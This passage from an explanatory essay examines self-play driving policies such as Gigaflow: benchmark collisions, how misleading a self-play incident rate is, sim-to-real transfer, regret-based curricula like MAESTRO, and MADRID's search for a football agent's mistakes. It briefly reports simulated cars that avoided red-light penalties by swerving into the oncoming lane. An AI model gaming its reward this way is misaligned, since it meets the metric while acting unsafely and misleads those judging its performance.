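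The researchers examined each collision in nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan, 15 collisions occurred in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, 187 collisions occurred in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. CARLA also penalises infractions other than collisions. A third of the infractions there came from gridlock among the benchmark's own vehicles, and a fifth came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road.

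Many of these are faults in the benchmarks, such as a car that appears inside another one. But people on real streets also step out without looking, and a driver has to expect it. Excluding all these cases would remove some of the rare situations that matter most.

### What the incident rate measures

When the policy controlled every vehicle, the cars drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before one crashed or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

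This comparison is much too favourable to the policy. For this test, the researchers set all the drivers to be cautious, removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and used ordinary traffic lights. The 3 million km figure is therefore a self-play score, and as in Overcooked, it is weak evidence of how the policy would drive with unfamiliar partners.

The Waymax results give a rough idea of how large the difference could be. Its 44,097 eight-second scenarios total 98 hours, so five at-fault collisions amount to about one every 20 hours. That is several thousand times more often than one incident in 17.5 years. Waymax is harder for reasons unrelated to conventions, because it starts the policy in the middle of recorded traffic and its vehicles sometimes swerve into others. Still, a buyer could not infer the Waymax collision rate from the figure of one incident in 17.5 years.

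The paper's abstract also says that the policy drove "amidst human drivers", which is misleading. Recordings of human drivers supplied the starting positions in nuPlan and Waymax, but IDM controlled how the other vehicles reacted.

Such traffic can be very easy to drive in. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that a planner can nearly solve the nuPlan test by staying in its lane and checking for collisions. Gigaflow's small lead on that test is therefore weak evidence that it negotiates well with other drivers.

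Distelzweig and colleagues then selected 1,000 scenes with more interaction and varied the traffic. They tested their own self-play policy, trained with one fixed reward, rather than Apple's. It scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among IDM vehicles and 38.8 among vehicles that replayed recordings. A hand-written planner, which had no training opponents, scored 29.1, 24.0 and 20.6 in the same traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents, but the planner lost almost as much in relative terms, so most of the self-play policy's decline probably came from harder traffic. The self-play policy also beat the planner in all eight kinds of traffic tested.

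A separate test measured how closely Gigaflow's road users resemble real ones. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human behaviour and 0.50 for leaving every road user standing still. Its score was therefore only slightly more than halfway from the stationary baseline to the human one.

### Steps towards real roads

The Gigaflow policy receives a list of the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users instead of camera or lidar data. A real car would first have to work out this information from its sensors.

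Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, address this gap with a version of DAgger. They first train a teacher by self-play, giving it exact positions as in Gigaflow. A student policy then drives every car in the simulator, seeing only simple images that show road users as boxes, and the teacher provides the path it would have taken in each situation. Finally, they retrain the part of the student that interprets images so it can handle real camera images.

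They tested the self-play student in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, instead of on a street. It averaged 38.5 points, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. The gain came mainly from medium-difficulty scenes. In the most difficult group, the "extreme" scenes, the self-play student scored only 21.6, against 32.5 for the network trained on human driving. *Pictura* (2026) goes further by running self-play directly on images from the driver's viewpoint, without a teacher that has more information.

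Sisask and colleagues trained a driving policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they want it to drive a real car. As of August 2026 they had not done so, and they considered the policy's collision rate too high. In tests, two copies of the policy never collided in 63 encounters at junctions where one car should have given way, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of them. Hiding the give-way lines changed who yielded in only one encounter. The copies seem to have developed their own convention, which could cause problems on a real street because an Estonian driver on the main road would not follow it.

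Some of the cars also avoided red lights by swerving into the oncoming lane. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, which covered only their own lane. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped 39% of the time.

Gigaflow would not necessarily fail in the same ways. The network in these tests was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had 57 years of simulated experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights in CARLA, although its designers seem to have modelled them much as these tests did. But neither system learned human driving conventions from people. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data.

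How much the copies themselves contribute is also uncertain. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained alongside its own copies did about as well on average as one trained among recorded and IDM vehicles. But at most ten other vehicles ran the policy, so this does not rule out a benefit from the dense and varied traffic in Gigaflow.

### Choosing situations by regret

Gigaflow generates situations at random and then discards the uninformative moments. A more deliberate method uses a second process to choose what the agent practises. Many such methods look for high regret. If S(π, e) is the average score of policy π in situation e, its regret there is

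regret(π, e) = max S(π′, e) − S(π, e),

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Suppose the process has generated three situations for a car:

| Situation | Best possible score | Car's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Merge before a closed lane | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Street blocked from wall to wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A process that picked the situation with the lowest score would keep sending the car to the blocked street, even though no driver could get through. Choosing by highest regret sends it to the merge instead. If practice raises the car's score there to 85, regret drops to 5 and the process moves on, perhaps to a merge with less room.

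Practice may not help even when regret is high. A car that never completes a merge has no successful attempts to learn from, much as the trained agents in ALEM never learned to build together. The best possible score is also usually unknown. If the process estimates it from the car's highest-scoring attempt, a situation that depends on chance can look like one that requires skill.

Researchers are applying related ideas to driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher policy creates difficult but solvable scenarios. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines self-play with a curriculum of scenarios whose starting positions and goals come from Waymo's recordings.

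### Choosing the opponent and the environment together

With other agents present, regret depends on both the place and the opponent. Suppose a racing agent has the following regrets against two opponents on two tracks:

| | Winding track | Straight track | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast opponent | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| Blocking opponent | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 40 | 35 | |

If one process picks the opponent with the higher average regret and another picks the track the same way, the agent will race the fast opponent on the winding track, where its regret is only 20. The pair with the highest regret is the fast opponent on the straight track, at 70, and even the blocking opponent on the winding track would have been a better choice.

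*MAESTRO* (2023), later included in Samvelyan's thesis, describes a method that avoids this. The method keeps a separate store of difficult environments for each opponent. When the program generates a new environment, it measures the agent's regret there against a particular opponent and adds the environment to that opponent's store if the regret is high. It updates the regret values as the agent improves.

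In theory, this leads to a policy that minimises the largest regret over all pairs:

min over π of max over (e, opponent) of regret(π, e, opponent).

The guarantee applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the process choosing the pairs can improve by changing its strategy alone. Real training may end far from equilibrium.

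Samvelyan tested MAESTRO's agents on laser tag levels designed by people and on Formula 1 tracks, none of which they had trained on, and had them play against agents trained by rival methods. MAESTRO's agents did better overall than agents from several strong rival methods. During training, the laser tag levels had gained more walls and the race tracks more sharp turns, although nobody had specified that order. These results support choosing the level and the opponent together, at least in competitive games.

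### Searching for a football team's mistakes

Researchers can also use the same measure to find faults in a trained agent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), which is included in Samvelyan's thesis, presents a search method called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, a program that learned to control a full team of eleven in a football video game, partly through self-play.

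MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell and each of several reference teams, it stores the starting position with the highest regret found so far. It then repeats three steps:

1. It takes a stored position and alters it slightly.
2. It estimates TiZero's regret there, using the reference team to show what a better result would be.
3. If the regret is higher than that of the position already stored in the relevant cell, the new position replaces it.

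If a generally weaker reference team gets a better result than TiZero from the same position, TiZero must be making a mistake there. The cells keep the search from returning hundreds of versions of one mistake. The search found tactical errors in many parts of the pitch, including one involving the offside rule.

The attackers in Go had to steer KataGo into a losing position from the start of a game, whereas MADRID sets the positions of the players and the ball directly. It can therefore find mistakes that no opponent has learned to provoke, but some of its positions may never arise in a real match. Developers still get a varied list of faults to repair, and the failed defences in Go show why many versions of one fault are not enough.

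### Situations outside the generator

MADRID can move footballers around, but it cannot show how TiZero would play on a waterlogged pitch if the game does not simulate water. Random generation and selection by regret have the same limit, because neither can produce a situation that the simulator cannot represent. MAESTRO's guarantee also covers only the environments and opponents available to it.

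Gigaflow has several such gaps. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians, cyclists and cars all move by the same equations, which describe a steered vehicle, so a simulated pedestrian cannot step sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving, its own rewards and its own goals. Gigaflow also doesn't model how one object hides another, so a child never comes suddenly into view from behind a parked van. Its only static obstacles are immobile vehicles, which leaves out objects such as a fire hose across a lane.

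Longer training would not fill these gaps. Gigaflow could simulate another 1.6 billion km without producing a flooded road like the one in San Antonio. A generative world model such as Waymo's can at least depict one.
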